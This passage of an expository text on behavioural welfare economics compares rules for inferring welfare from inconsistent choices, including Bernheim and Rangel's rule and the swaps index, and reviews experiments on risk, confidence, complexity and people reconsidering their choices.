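*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) describes a choice situation as a pair (X, d), where X is the menu of available options and d is the frame, such as the time of the choice, the default option or the way the information appears. The same menu under two frames counts as two situations, and the person may choose differently in them. The welfare-relevant domain is the set of situations whose choices the analyst accepts as evidence of what is good for the person. To discard a choice as unreliable, the analyst removes its situation from this domain.

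Before discarding any choices, the analyst has to decide which circumstances belong to the option and which to the frame. If every circumstance were part of the option, as in Joe's "cake at the front", no option would appear in two situations. Choices would then never conflict, but the analyst could not use them to learn about preferences in other situations. Bernheim and Rangel suggest imagining that someone else makes the decision on the person's behalf. A car's colour stays the same whoever picks it, so it belongs to the option, while the pressure of having ten seconds to decide disappears when another person decides, so it belongs to the frame.

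The test must be applied carefully. Suppose someone picks a sandwich over a hot lunch because their train leaves in five minutes. The train would still leave in five minutes if a friend ordered for them, so the hurry affects the meal itself, and an analyst who discarded the choice as hurried would lose good evidence of their preferences. Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts will disagree about which choices to discard, and their rule for deriving a ranking works whichever choices are kept.

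### Ranking by unambiguous choice

Option x ranks above option y if the person never chooses y when x is available. Let C(X, d) be the set of options the person is willing to choose from menu X under frame d. Then x P\* y if y is never in C(X, d) when the situation (X, d) is in the domain and X contains both options. Bernheim and Rangel then say that the person "unambiguously" chooses x over y, although the person may sometimes choose a third option instead.

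They define welfare in terms of choice itself and do not claim that this relation reveals hidden preferences. They therefore avoid assuming the inner rational agent that Infante and colleagues criticise. Bernheim has since said, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, that he no longer fully agrees with every position in his earlier papers.

The relation has no cycles, provided that the domain includes a choice from every finite set of options. Suppose x ranks above y, y above z, and z above x, and the person is offered all three. They cannot choose y because x is available, z because y is available, or x because z is available. But they must choose something, so this cycle is impossible. The same argument rules out longer cycles when the person is offered every option in the cycle. Therefore, every finite menu contains at least one option that no other option in the menu outranks.

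Choices from pairs alone would not be enough to rule out cycles. Bernheim and Rangel imagine a person who picks a from {a, b}, b from {b, c} and c from {a, c}, which forms a cycle. If the person also picks a from {a, b, c}, they have chosen a with c available, so c no longer ranks above a and the cycle disappears. a still ranks above b, and b above c, but there is no ranking between a and c. The relation is therefore not always transitive, although it has no cycles.

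Ten options form 1,013 menus of two or more, so an analyst will rarely observe a choice from each. Bernheim and Rangel assume that a theory of the person's behaviour can predict the missing choices. If an analyst discards every choice from some menu, the inferred preferences are no longer guaranteed to be free of cycles.

If the person picked x from a menu in some frame within the domain, the rule ranks no other option on that menu above x. Bernheim and Rangel prove that any other relation with this property ranks fewer pairs. The rule can also count options that the person passed over as defensible choices. Someone might take strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavour, but take nothing when there are thirty. They have chosen strawberry over taking nothing and taking nothing over strawberry, so neither ranks above the other, and both count as defensible choices from the large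 display.

### Why the ranking is often incomplete

If a person picks x over y a thousand times and y over x once, the rule ranks neither above the other. As long as the domain includes a choice from every menu, adding choices can only remove rankings, and discarding choices can only add them. An analyst who wants a fuller ranking therefore has a reason to discard more choices.

Asking the person which of their choices should count does not avoid this problem. Norah, from the earlier example, picks an apple a week ahead and a Snickers bar on the day. If we ask her a week ahead which choice should stand, she is as far from eating as when she picked the apple. Bernheim and Rangel treat her answer as another choice made in another frame. It resolves the conflict only if the analyst discards the choice it contradicts, which requires a reason to trust the answer more than that choice.

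A gap in the ranking shows that the person's choices conflict, but the options may still be comparable, meaning that the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.

The size of the gaps depends on how strongly frames affect the person. Bernheim and Rangel consider someone whose valuation of a good shifts with an anchor, such as an arbitrary number mentioned beforehand. The person maximises u(y) + d·v(z), where z is the amount of the good, y is the amount of everything else, and the anchor sets the weight d. Suppose d can be anywhere from 1 to 2. A trade that raises v by 2 and lowers u by 1 is attractive at every weight, so the rule ranks it as an improvement. A trade that raises v by 2 and lowers u by 3 is attractive when d is 2 but not when d is 1, so the rule doesn't rank it. As the range of d narrows, the gaps shrink and the ranking approaches the one standard welfare economics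 would give.

The gaps may be small in practice. Bouacida and Martin (2021), in *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, tested two approaches that, like this one, do not rely on a model of the person's decision process. In standard laboratory and field data, these approaches usually left little ambiguity about what a person should select from each menu. By contrast, an earlier draft of the paper reports that Bernheim and Rangel's approach gave no clear guidance for most hypothetical patterns of choice. Real people's choices were inconsistent, but much less so than they could have been. The result may not carry over to data that cover a wider range of frames, since each new frame is another opportunity for choices to conflict.

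### Ranking by the fewest swaps

Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, propose a rule that produces a complete ranking even when choices conflict. For every possible strict ranking of the options, the analyst looks at each recorded choice and counts the available options ranked above the one the person took. For example, if the person took the dessert ranked fourth of five, the count is three, because three desserts would have to swap places with it to make it the best available. The analyst adds up these counts for each ranking and selects the ranking with the lowest total.

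In symbols, let f(A, a) be the share of recorded choices in which the person faced menu A and took a. The swaps index is the smallest value, over all rankings P, of

Σ f(A, a) × (number of options x in A that P ranks above a),

where the sum runs over all combinations of menu and choice. An index of zero means that a single ranking explains every choice. Two rankings can tie for the lowest total, but Apesteguia and Ballester show that this is exceptional across the possible patterns of choice.

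Apesteguia and Ballester applied the swaps index to an experiment by William Harbaugh, Kate Krause and Timothy Berry, in which 128 people aged 7, 11 or 21 each chose from eleven menus of bundles of two goods. Seventy participants were fully consistent. For the others, Apesteguia and Ballester compared the index with an older measure, the smallest number of choices that an analyst must drop to make the rest consistent. One participant needed only two dropped choices but five swaps, because their inconsistent choices passed over several better bundles. Another needed three dropped choices and three swaps, so the two measures disagree about which participant was less consistent. Such disagreements were uncommon, and the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.97 among the inconsistent participants.

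Apesteguia and Ballester interpret the number of swaps as a measure of lost welfare. This treats every step down the ranking as an equal loss, whether the step is between two similar desserts or from a safe medicine to a dangerous one. They also describe a version in which the analyst weights pairs differently, but those weights must come from information other than the choices.

The swaps rule uses choices about other pairs as indirect evidence, so it can contradict Bernheim and Rangel's rule. In a case that Apesteguia and Ballester describe, with numbers added here, a person makes 100 choices: x from {x, y} 49 times, y from {y, z} 49 times, y from {x, y, z} once and z from {x, z} once. The person never picks x when z is available, so Bernheim and Rangel's rule unambiguously ranks z above x. The swaps rule puts x above z, because the ranking x, y, z requires only two swaps, while any ranking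 that puts y above x or z above y requires at least 49.

### One set of choices under both rules

A smaller example makes it possible to trace each conclusion to its source. Suppose an analyst records ten choices:

| Menu | Choices |
|---|---|
| {a, b} | a three times, b once |
| {b, c} | b three times |
| {a, c} | c twice, a once |

Under Bernheim and Rangel's rule, the only ranking is b above c. The person has sometimes chosen a over b and sometimes b over a, and the same is true of a and c, so the rule doesn't rank a against either.

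For the swaps rule, the analyst checks all six rankings. Every menu here has two options, so a choice costs one swap if it goes against the ranking and nothing otherwise. The ranking a, b, c costs one swap for the choice of b over a and two for the choices of c over a, making three in total. Suppose the analyst then learns that the person made both choices of c over a in a hurry, and discards them. The totals become:

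| Ranking, best first | Swaps, all ten choices | Swaps, hurried choices discarded |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 3 | 1 |
| b, c, a | 4 | 4 |
| b, a, c | 5 | 3 |
| c, a, b | 5 | 5 |
| a, c, b | 6 | 4 |
| c, b, a | 7 | 7 |

The swaps rule selects a, b, c both times, but the total falls from 3 to 1. Bernheim and Rangel's rule now ranks a above c as well as b above c, but still does not rank a against b.

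The ranking of b above c comes from the data, because all three relevant choices agree and both rules give this result with or without the hurried choices. More data could still change it, since a single choice of c from {a, b, c} would remove it under Bernheim and Rangel's rule.

Under that rule, a ranks above c only because the analyst discarded the two direct choices of c over a, leaving the one choice of a over c. Under the swaps rule, a ranks above c even when those two choices are included. The majority choices form a cycle, with a over b, b over c and c over a, so any complete ranking has to go against at least one of them. Going against the majority for c over a requires the fewest swaps.

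The ranking of a above b comes from the swaps rule, under which three choices of a against one of b are enough. They are not enough under Bernheim and Rangel's rule. Discarding choices does not affect this pair.

The index falls from 3/10 to 1/8 because the analyst removed two choices that disagreed with the ranking a, b, c. Apesteguia and Ballester suggest that a low index makes the selected ranking more credible. But this fall is not new support for a, b, c, since an analyst could make any ranking look credible by discarding enough of the choices against it.

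Discarding different choices would give different results. Suppose the analyst treats the less common choice from each pair as a slip, and drops the one choice of b over a and the one choice of a over c. Bernheim and Rangel's rule now produces a cycle, which is possible because the data include no choice from {a, b, c}. The swaps rule still selects a, b, c, with a total of 2 swaps. In practice, analysts may well disagree about what to discard. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) compared three methods of identifying choices that people could improve on. The methods identified different choices and had conflicting implications for people's attitudes to risk.

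The swaps rule is also sensitive to how often each menu comes up. Suppose the person had faced {a, c} nine times instead of three, and had chosen c six times and a three times, the same proportions as before. The ranking that needs the fewest swaps would then be b, c, a, with six swaps against seven for a, b, c, so option a would fall from first place to last.

Bernheim and Rangel object to relying on frequency for related reasons. An analyst could count the frames in which a person makes a choice or the number of times the person encounters each frame in daily life, and the two counts may support different options. The person may also understand the options best in a rare frame. Bernheim and Rangel's own rule avoids these problems by ignoring frequency, but under it a single slip can block a ranking as easily as a settled habit can.

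### Treating inconsistent choices as noise

Counting choices makes more sense if a person has a true ranking and departs from it by mistake. Many economists build this assumption into a structural model. They specify a form for the person's utility and a process that produces errors, then estimate the utilities from the choices. In *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility and Empirically Informed Welfare Analysis*, Rees-Jones (2024) explains the general approach, in which the analyst assumes that people pursue their incentives imperfectly, perhaps because they hold false beliefs or are affected by psychological forces.

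Apesteguia and Ballester show that the swaps rule recovers the true ranking in many such models. They require that, for any two options, the person choose the better one at least as often as the worse one across all the menus that contain both, and strictly more often if the person ever faces the two as a pair. Any ranking other than the true one has two neighbouring options in the wrong order. Exchanging them changes the swap count only for choices in which the person took one of the two while the other was available. Since the person took the better option at least as often, the exchange cannot increase the total number of swaps. Repeating this step leads to the true ranking, so no ranking has a lower total. If the data include every menu, the true ranking is the only one with that total.

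The condition holds in several common models. In a random utility model, each option's utility receives a random error, drawn in the same way for every option on the menu, and the person takes the option with the highest total. In a tremble model, the person usually takes the best option but sometimes overlooks it and takes another. In a model of costly control, the person accepts some risk of error because choosing carefully takes effort.

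The condition can fail if people do not notice all their options. Suppose a shopper notices the better of two phones 10 per cent of the time and the worse one 90 per cent of the time, independently, and buys the better of the phones they notice. They buy the better phone on 10 per cent of visits and the worse one on 81 per cent, so the swaps rule ranks the worse phone above the better one. Bernheim and Rangel's rule leaves them unranked. Lu and Netzer extend the swaps index to ordinary consumer choice, where there are infinitely many possible bundles, and likewise find that the condition for recovering true preferences holds in some models and fails in others.

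In the ten-choice example, the majority choices form a cycle, so no ranking satisfies the condition. After the analyst discards the hurried choices, the ranking a, b, c does. This does not prove that the hurried choices were mistakes, because with so few observations, random errors could have produced the original cycle even if the person had a true ranking.

A structural model can also give a third answer from the same data. The logit model, a widely used random utility model, sets the probability of choosing a from {a, b} at

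e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)),

and treats other pairs in the same way. The utilities that make the ten choices most probable put a and b exactly level, with c below them. Under these utilities, the person picks a or b with equal probability from {a, b}, and picks either of them over c two times out of three. This fits because a and b have the same record overall, with four choices each from seven appearances, three of them against c.

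If the analyst discards the two hurried choices, the best-fitting utilities put a above b. Neither discarded choice was between a and b, but the logit model also uses choices between a and c to estimate a's value relative to b. The logit method and the swaps rule would agree given enough choices by someone who followed the logit model. When they disagree, either there are too few data or the person does not choose as the model assumes.

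Choices alone cannot confirm that the estimated utility measures what is good for the person. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Bernheim, 2008) gives the example of someone who must either split a prize equally with a partner or keep all of it. The person splits it to avoid feeling guilty, but might have been happier if someone else had made them keep the whole prize.

To make the point general, Bernheim writes the person's well-being as f(x) minus a penalty for guilt. The penalty depends on how far x falls short of the most virtuous option available, as measured by another function, g. If guilt is painful enough, the person always chooses the most virtuous option and never feels guilt. Their choices are consistent and reveal g, but their well-being depends only on f, which has no effect on what they choose. Two people with the same g and different f would always make the same choices, even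 though different policies would be good for them.

An analyst can exclude such cases by assuming that well-being depends only on the option the person ends up with. Bernheim argues that this assumption needs justification from outside the choice data. He adds that some decision procedures produce regular choices without any coherent objective, so in those cases a structural model has no true preferences to estimate.

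### How the analyst's values affect the result

In *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2025) argue that analysts should state the values they rely on when they infer welfare from choices. They consider normative individualism arguably the most desirable principle to keep from their earlier work, and show that an analyst who defines welfare in advance may violate it.

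Normative individualism helps explain the disagreement over the 100 choices. The person never chose x over z, and chose z the one time they faced only those two options. The principle therefore rules out x being better than z, so an analyst who adopts the swaps ranking has to reject it. The analyst may have good reason to do so, since 98 choices involving y suggest that the single choice of z was a slip. But the number of choices on each side does not determine whether indirect evidence should override the only direct choice.

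Bernheim and Rangel's rule respects normative individualism, but Lecouteux and Mitrouchev complain that it lacks a clear theory of error, an account that identifies in advance which choices are mistakes. Much of the practical result then depends on which choices the analyst discards. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev think economists should pay more attention to explaining errors and less to defining welfare.

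They propose their own value, which they call consumer autonomy. It weakens consumer sovereignty by letting the analyst defer to a choice only if the person knows about the irrelevant features that influenced it. This knowledge is necessary but not sufficient, because a smoker may know exactly what triggers a craving and still wish the trigger had no effect.

Suppose the person in the ten-choice example did not realise that time pressure was pushing them towards c. Under consumer autonomy, the analyst should not assume that c was better for them on those two occasions. It does not follow that a was better, although Bernheim and Rangel's rule implies this once the analyst drops the two choices. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev would rather make the person aware of the influence than infer what they would have chosen without it. If the person still wanted c after learning about the effect of time pressure,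 the analyst would have a reason to put the two choices back.

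## Finding out which choices are unreliable

An analyst who wants to discard a choice needs evidence that something went wrong with it. Bernheim and colleagues, whose comparison of three tests came up earlier, look for improvable choices. A choice is improvable if a perfect optimiser with the same information and the person's own objectives would have chosen differently. This category is wider than mistakes. A shopper who buys the usual brand because comparing forty others would take all afternoon may be right to save the effort, but the choice is still improvable if a perfect optimiser, who compares brands without effort, would have found a better one.

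### Where a decision can go wrong

In their model, a person picks an action x from a set of available actions X. Given the person's information I, each action leads to various consequences y with various probabilities, which the model writes as F(y | x, I). The function u represents the person's objectives by ranking these distributions of consequences. The best choice is the x in X with the highest value of

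u(F(· | x, I)).

Expected utility is one form that u can take, but the model allows others.

Suppose someone is choosing health insurance. They may overlook a plan and so choose from the wrong set Z, or misread what a plan covers and so rely on the wrong probabilities G. Bernheim and colleagues call this characterisation failure. In judgement failure, the person pursues the wrong objective, v instead of u. In optimisation failure, they understand every plan and know what they want, but miss the best plan because they seriously considered only the first three. Someone who makes any of these failures may still pick the best plan by luck, but the choice is poor evidence of what they value.

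Bernheim and colleagues doubt that anyone could prove a judgement failure. An analyst might claim that people drink too much sugary soda because they give too little weight to their health, and support this by showing that people forget about their health when they buy soda, hold false beliefs about the risks, or don't realise what those risks mean for the length and quality of their lives. But these are all failures to understand the consequences. If someone knows all the consequences and still thinks the soda is worth it, the analyst has no further facts to cite. By this standard, an analyst could not discard Joe's choice of cake merely because he gave pleasure too much weight.

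The remaining failures are those of understanding and of optimisation. A test for either can flag a good choice or miss a bad one, and Bernheim and colleagues consider the first error worse. Passing one test does not show that a choice is sound, and the analyst can apply further tests that may catch a bad choice the first one missed. But no later test restores a good choice that the analyst has already discarded. A government may also use the result to overrule what people freely chose, which in the liberal tradition requires a high standard of proof.

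### Testing what people understood

The most common method is to check whether the person understood the problem. Bernheim and colleagues tested this method in an experiment with 999 people in the United States, the first of several that together covered more than 4,000 subjects and 74,000 decisions. They studied two familiar patterns in choices between gambles.

Small-stakes risk aversion is the tendency to turn down a small gamble in favour of a sure sum slightly smaller than the gamble's average payoff. Expected-utility theory has trouble explaining this, because a few dollars should hardly affect how much a person values another dollar. The common-ratio effect is a close relative of the Allais problem. Suppose a subject can have $23 for certain or an 80 per cent chance of $30. The experimenters then multiply both chances by 0.2, so the choice is between a 20 per cent chance of $23 and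 a 16 per cent chance of $30. Under the independence axiom, the subject's preference should stay the same, but people tend to move towards the riskier option.

Before any scaling down of the chances, the safe option's average payoff was a dollar higher than the gamble's in half the tasks and a dollar lower in the other half. Someone who always chose the higher average payoff would therefore choose the safe option half the time. Subjects chose it 74 per cent of the time when it was certain, and 15 percentage points less often when the experimenters scaled down the chances.

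Each option was a bag of coloured tickets. Before each choice, about two thirds of the subjects had to fill in a table giving the chance of drawing each colour and the prize attached to it. They made errors in 11 per cent of the tables for gambles. The two patterns were weaker after incorrect tables. Subjects took the certain option 75 per cent of the time after a correct table and 67 per cent after an incorrect one, and the common-ratio effect was 15 points after correct tables and 8 after incorrect ones. If misunderstanding caused the patterns, they should be stronger after incorrect tables, so this method gives no reason to attribute either pattern to improvable choices.

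The method assumes that the analyst knows which facts matter and can find out whether the person understands them. But people may care about different facts. Someone who chooses by the average payout needs to know it, while someone who doesn't care about averages could fail a question about them and still choose well.

Bernheim and colleagues used riskless tasks with a right answer to find out how much the tables missed. Instead of an 80 per cent chance of $30, the subject saw a bag in which every ticket paid "0.8 × $30", or $24, so preferring $23 was a mistake. Subjects chose correctly 97 per cent of the time after an accurate table and 65 per cent after an inaccurate one, so the tables were informative. But about a quarter of the wrong choices followed a perfect table. Some of these subjects may have distrusted their own arithmetic, since they leaned towards the option that needed no calculation.

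The gambles offer a rougher check, because some subjects faced the same odds twice with different sure sums. In 6 per cent of these pairs, they took the gamble when the safe option was better on average and refused it when the safe option was worse. Only a quarter of these reversals came with an error in either table. A reversal may only mean the person barely cared which option they got, but it is hard to treat both choices as good evidence of a definite preference.

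### Asking how confident people are

A second method is to ask people how confident they are in their choices. Subjects rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after each choice, and the analyst can discard choices with low ratings. This could catch any failure the person is aware of, including ones the analyst never thought of. It cannot catch errors that people make confidently, but other tests might.

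Bernheim and colleagues flagged choices rated below 50, which again came to 11 per cent of choices between gambles. Subjects took the safe option in 43 per cent of the flagged choices and 78 per cent of the rest. The common-ratio effect was 19 points among the unflagged choices and 15 points in the opposite direction among the flagged ones. An analyst using this method would conclude that the people choosing badly are those who do not show the two patterns.

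The method assumes that low confidence means the person thinks they could have chosen better. To test this, Bernheim and colleagues gave 600 new subjects eight possible reasons for being less than fully confident. Four implied a doubt about the decision, such as not having understood the options or having relied on a mental shortcut, while the rest did not, such as finding the options nearly equal or having picked an option whose outcome was uncertain. For choices between gambles, subjects gave their top rating to a reason that implied a doubt about the decision in 22 per cent of cases, and to one that did not in 87 per cent. (The figures add up to more than 100 because of ties.) In half of these cases, the top reason was that they couldn't be sure what they would get. In the riskless tasks, reasons that implied a doubt about the decision came top in 52 per cent of cases, so subjects could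 report such doubts when they had them.

Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber, who have used confidence questions widely, dispute this reading. They usually ask people how certain they are that a choice is their best decision, given their preferences and the available information, and use a comprehension check to warn them not to report the chance of winning. Bernheim and colleagues tried this wording on 349 people and got similar results, with 38 per cent for the first kind of reason and 81 per cent for the second. But Enke and Graeber (2026) argue in *A Note on “When Are Decisions Improvable?”* that people who say they can't be sure what they will get may mean that the risk makes it hard to know which option they prefer.

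Enke and Graeber repeated the survey with 206 people and added a question for those who cited this reason. In 74 per cent of the answers that rated it most important, people said that not knowing the payoff made them unsure which lottery they preferred. In the rest, they said only that they didn't know how much money they would get. Enke and Graeber also examined 948 choices between a gamble and a sure sum in an older dataset, in which each subject faced the same problem five times in a row. Subjects contradicted themselves more often when the gamble's payoffs were more spread out (correlation 0.53).

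This is good evidence that most people understood the confidence question. But low confidence is not a reliable sign of a bad choice, since a person can find a decision hard and still get it right. Enke and Graeber agree, and say they never proposed confidence as a general way to detect mistakes, though they concede that their earlier work was sometimes imprecise about this. They also point out that economists have not settled whether small-stakes risk aversion and the common-ratio effect are mistakes. The confidence ratings could therefore correctly identify who is choosing badly, even if the result looks odd.

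The remaining disagreement is partly about what the perfect optimiser knows. Enke and Graeber imagine a person who is unsure how cautious they are about money but makes the best decision they can given that uncertainty. They see no obvious sense in which the choice could be improved, because a planner with the same information would make the same choice. But Bernheim and colleagues give their planner full knowledge of the person's objectives. If there is a fact about how cautious the person really is, that planner could do better. If there isn't, the person is in the same position as SuperReasoner in the cafeteria, and there is nothing more for the planner to know.

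### Matching the choice with a task that has a right answer

The third method is to look for the same pattern in choices where it can only be an error. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, asked people to value sets of 100 boxes with money in them. One set had $25 in 90 boxes and nothing in the other 10. In the lottery version, the experimenter would open one box at random and pay what was inside. In the "mirror" version, the experimenter would pay the average of all 100 boxes, so the set was worth exactly $22.50. Subjects chose between the boxes and a rising series of sure amounts, and the amount at which they switched showed how much they valued the boxes.

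With lotteries, people tend to value a small chance of a gain at more than its average payout and a large chance at less, and to do the reverse with losses. This is called the fourfold pattern. People also tend to give losses more weight than equal gains, which is called loss aversion. Both are central to prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. Oprea found both in the mirrors too, which involved no risk. There, the fourfold pattern was 97 per cent as strong as in the lotteries, and loss aversion 80 per cent. Subjects who showed the patterns more strongly in one version also tended to do so in the other (correlation 0.62). Only 14 per cent of subjects showed them in lotteries but not in mirrors.

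Oprea concluded that the patterns arise largely because it is hard to work out what a lottery is worth, and that economists should not build them into judgements of welfare. He did not claim that people have no real attitudes to risk. When the subjects were students and the stakes were five times as high, the mirrors matched the lotteries less closely, at 82 per cent for the fourfold pattern and 54 per cent for loss aversion.

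The argument holds only if people go wrong in the matched task for a reason that also affects the original one. *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment* (Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues, 2025) argued that many of Oprea's subjects were simply confused. Three quarters had got at least one comprehension question wrong. Among the other quarter, median valuations of mirrors matched the mirrors' actual payoffs, but median valuations of lotteries were still roughly what prospect theory predicts.

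Uri Simonsohn explained on the blog Data Colada how carelessness alone could produce the fourfold pattern. Someone who switches at a random point on a list running up to $25 will usually overvalue a 10 per cent chance of $25, which pays $2.50 on average, and undervalue a 90 per cent chance. Some subjects in Oprea's data do seem to have answered this way, as 21 per cent gave a higher value to a plainly worse prospect, compared with about 3 per cent in earlier studies.

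In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) answered that the questions were meant to teach the rules, and that error rates fell by more than half as subjects worked through them. Even among subjects with no errors, the average mirror valuation deviated in the direction of prospect theory, and the correlation between mirrors and lotteries was about as strong. These findings are compatible with the critics' medians because most subjects who understood the task priced the mirrors correctly, while the minority who mispriced them tended to err in one direction. Oprea also counts careless answers among the shortcuts he set out to study. We cannot tell from his data how common such answers were in the older experiments behind prospect theory, where far fewer people gave incoherent valuations.

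### What remains when people know there is no risk

At first, Bernheim and colleagues' riskless tasks gave a result like Oprea's. Among subjects who filled in their tables only after making all their choices, the patterns were nearly as strong in the riskless tasks as in the gambles. Under the matching method, both patterns would therefore count as improvable, while under the confidence method their absence would count as improvable.

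Bernheim and colleagues then asked why the patterns matched. If people multiply badly in the riskless task and make the same error when they evaluate gambles, their choices between gambles could be improved. But if they mistake the riskless task for a gamble and apply their usual caution, only their riskless choices are faulty. The tables supported the second explanation. Subjects who filled them in before choosing described 12 per cent of riskless tasks as risky. They took the "safe" option in 71 per cent of those tasks, compared with 53 per cent of the others. The apparent common-ratio effect was 23 points in the tasks they described as risky and 4 points in the rest.

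Later experiments tried to prevent the confusion. In one, 300 people saw a reminder in a red box that the task involved no risk. Another, with 1,200 people, used a display like Oprea's. Both tasks had the same tickets, and the riskless task paid the average of all of them. The table shows how often subjects took the certain or "safe" option, in per cent, and the size of the common-ratio effect, in percentage points.

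| Condition | Safe option, gambles | Safe option, riskless | Common-ratio effect, gambles | Common-ratio effect, riskless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables after all choices | 76 | 64 | 17 | 14 |
| Tables before each choice | 74 | 55 | 15 | 6 |
| Reminder of no risk | 77 | 56 | 14 | 8 |
| Average of all tickets, no reminder | 78 | 60 | 14 | 4 |
| Average of all tickets, with reminder | 76 | 53 | 10 | 2 |
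| Average of all tickets, no comprehension errors | 81 | 49 | 16 | 0 |

The patterns persist in the gambles and mostly disappear from the riskless tasks. Subjects still made many errors, but these no longer looked like caution about risk. In the version with the average of all tickets and a reminder, they chose the smaller payment 27 per cent of the time.

Oprea suggested that people who fail comprehension questions are inattentive and take the same shortcuts in every task. Bernheim and colleagues reply that people who pass should then show weaker patterns in the gambles too, but in their data these people showed slightly stronger patterns. In Oprea's data they showed weaker ones. The question format may explain the difference, because careless answers on a long price list tend to create the fourfold pattern, whereas careless choices between two options push the results towards an even split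 and hide any risk aversion.

Some of the pattern in the riskless tasks persisted when people recognised that there was no risk. Bernheim and colleagues attribute part of it to doubts about arithmetic. In an experiment with 375 people, when the second option paid more, people chose it 93 per cent of the time if only the first option required a calculation, but 84 per cent of the time if only the second did. Avoiding an option because one might have miscalculated its value is different from misjudging a gamble, so this too gives no reason to discard the cautious choices.

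This doesn't prove that those choices express people's real attitudes to risk. The tables missed a quarter of the errors in easy tasks with a right answer, and probably miss more in gambles. Bernheim and colleagues also didn't test the fourfold pattern or loss aversion. Their results undermine one argument for calling cautious choices improvable, and they conclude that analysts need better tests. Other existing tests, such as Nielsen and Rehbeck's, check for choices of dominated options or violations of the axioms.

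### When several methods agree

Enke and Graeber defend a more cautious use of these methods, calling a pattern a mistake only when independent kinds of evidence agree. They think the evidence does agree in the case of how people value delayed payments. In the standard model, exponential discounting, each extra month of delay reduces a payment's value by the same percentage. People's choices usually follow a hyperbolic pattern instead, with value falling steeply over the first few months and slowly after that. Many economists take this as a sign that people are especially attached to immediate rewards.

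*Complexity and Time* (Enke, Graeber and Oprea 2024, published in the *Journal of the European Economic Association* in 2025) tested whether the difficulty of the task could explain the hyperbolic pattern, in which people seem less impatient per year over longer delays. 500 people valued delayed payments, such as $50 in 12 months, and immediate payments such as "$50 shrunk 12 times", by 4 per cent each time. The second is worth 50 × 0.96¹², or about $30.64. Subjects undervalued payments shrunk a few times and overvalued payments shrunk many times. As a result, their apparent yearly impatience fell by 4.8 percentage points with each additional year's worth of shrinking, compared with 5.6 points for each additional year of real delay. The hyperbolic pattern was thus 86 per cent as strong without any delay.

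In a separate group of 645 people, participants had some doubt about whether their stated value was right in 75 per cent of decisions. When people had doubts, their yearly impatience was 4.5 times as high for delays of about a month as for delays of seven years, compared with twice as high when they had none. This difference was also larger among people who gave different answers to the same question, and among people who had to work out dates or payments from algebraic expressions within 25 seconds. Most of the choices about delay were hypothetical, but the links with doubt and inconsistency also appeared among 500 people who could win real food-delivery vouchers.

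Confusion between the two tasks is a less likely explanation here than in the risk experiments. Enke and colleagues used only each person's first task for the main comparison, and people who began with shrunken payments did not yet know they would be asked about delays. The experiment with algebraic expressions also changed the difficulty directly, so its result does not depend on what people mean by "confident".

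The share of the pattern that is due to error is less certain. The fall in impatience was only a tenth as large among decisions with neither doubt nor inconsistency as among the rest, so Enke and colleagues infer that valuation errors cause at least 90 per cent of it. That inference treats every doubtful or inconsistent answer as an error. But a person with no definite view of what $40 in seven years is worth today would also feel unsure and answer differently on different occasions. Enke and Graeber now prefer to describe such answers as reasonable responses to imperfect information about one's own preferences, rather than as mistakes or expressions of unusual tastes. On that description, an analyst who discards the doubtful answers learns how people who are sure of their answers value delay, but not what the others would have said if they had been sure.

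## Experiments in which people reconsider their choices

Savage proposed to judge his principle by whether people who violate it still want to do so after thorough deliberation. Since the 1960s, researchers have run experiments along these lines. They record people's initial choices, point out a conflict with an axiom, and let people choose again. Participants decide for themselves which of their choices were wrong, whereas methods based on confidence ratings or matched tasks leave that decision to the analyst.

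The main risk is a demand effect, in which participants change their behaviour because they guess what the experimenter wants. People who learn that two of their choices conflict may suspect that they are supposed to resolve the conflict.

### Arguments for and against the axioms

In 1968, Kenneth MacCrimmon asked business executives to make a series of choices and read arguments for and against five axioms of decision theory. He then discussed the axioms with them for about half an hour and let them revise their choices. Most of their choices followed the axioms, either from the start or after the discussion. But *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) notes that later researchers distrusted the open discussion, because an experimenter can steer people towards an answer without meaning to.

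In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky used written arguments instead. They gave 29 people the Allais problem with hypothetical prizes. Those who had violated the sure-thing principle read Savage's case for it, and those who had followed it read Allais's case against it. Everyone then chose again, and violations were still the most common pattern. In a second experiment, people read both arguments before choosing. Most then followed expected-utility theory in the Allais problem, yet they rated the argument against the principle as more compelling.

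Humphrey and Kruse repeated the first experiment in 2024 with 147 people and real money. The share who violated the principle was about 41 per cent both before and after reading an argument. At first, violations in Allais's direction were roughly as common as those in the opposite direction. After the arguments, 50 people violated the principle in Allais's direction and only 11 in the opposite one. According to *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026), a second study by Humphrey and Kruse in 2025 supports the same conclusion.

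Of the 60 people who read Savage's case, 32 switched to following the principle, and of the 87 who read Allais's case, 31 switched to his pattern. The difference in these rates suggests that people did not simply obey whatever they read, although some in each group may have switched to please the experimenter. Either way, people's choices after deliberation depended on what they had read, so an analyst who treated the second set of choices as their idealised preferences would probably have found different preferences by giving them different things to read.

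### Showing people their own inconsistencies

Benjamin and colleagues tried to make people reconsider their choices without arguing for anything. They asked 596 Cornell University students to imagine investing for retirement. The outcomes were amounts of money to spend each year from age 65, with no other income. At age 35, the student chose between a safe investment, A, and a risky one, B. In one version, A led to $100,000 a year, while B led to a second choice at age 50, with equal chances of good and bad times. In good times, the student could take $150,000 or an even gamble between $225,000 and $108,000. In bad times, the student could take $72,000 or an even gamble between $108,000 and $52,000.

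The students made these choices in seven frames, such as a tree diagram of the whole plan or a pair of lotteries with the probabilities multiplied out. Benjamin and colleagues ordered the frames so that each neighbouring pair tests one simple axiom, which says that people should choose the same way in both frames. These six axioms, together with transitivity, completeness and continuity, are equivalent to expected-utility theory for choices made over time. Benjamin and colleagues assumed completeness and continuity without testing them.

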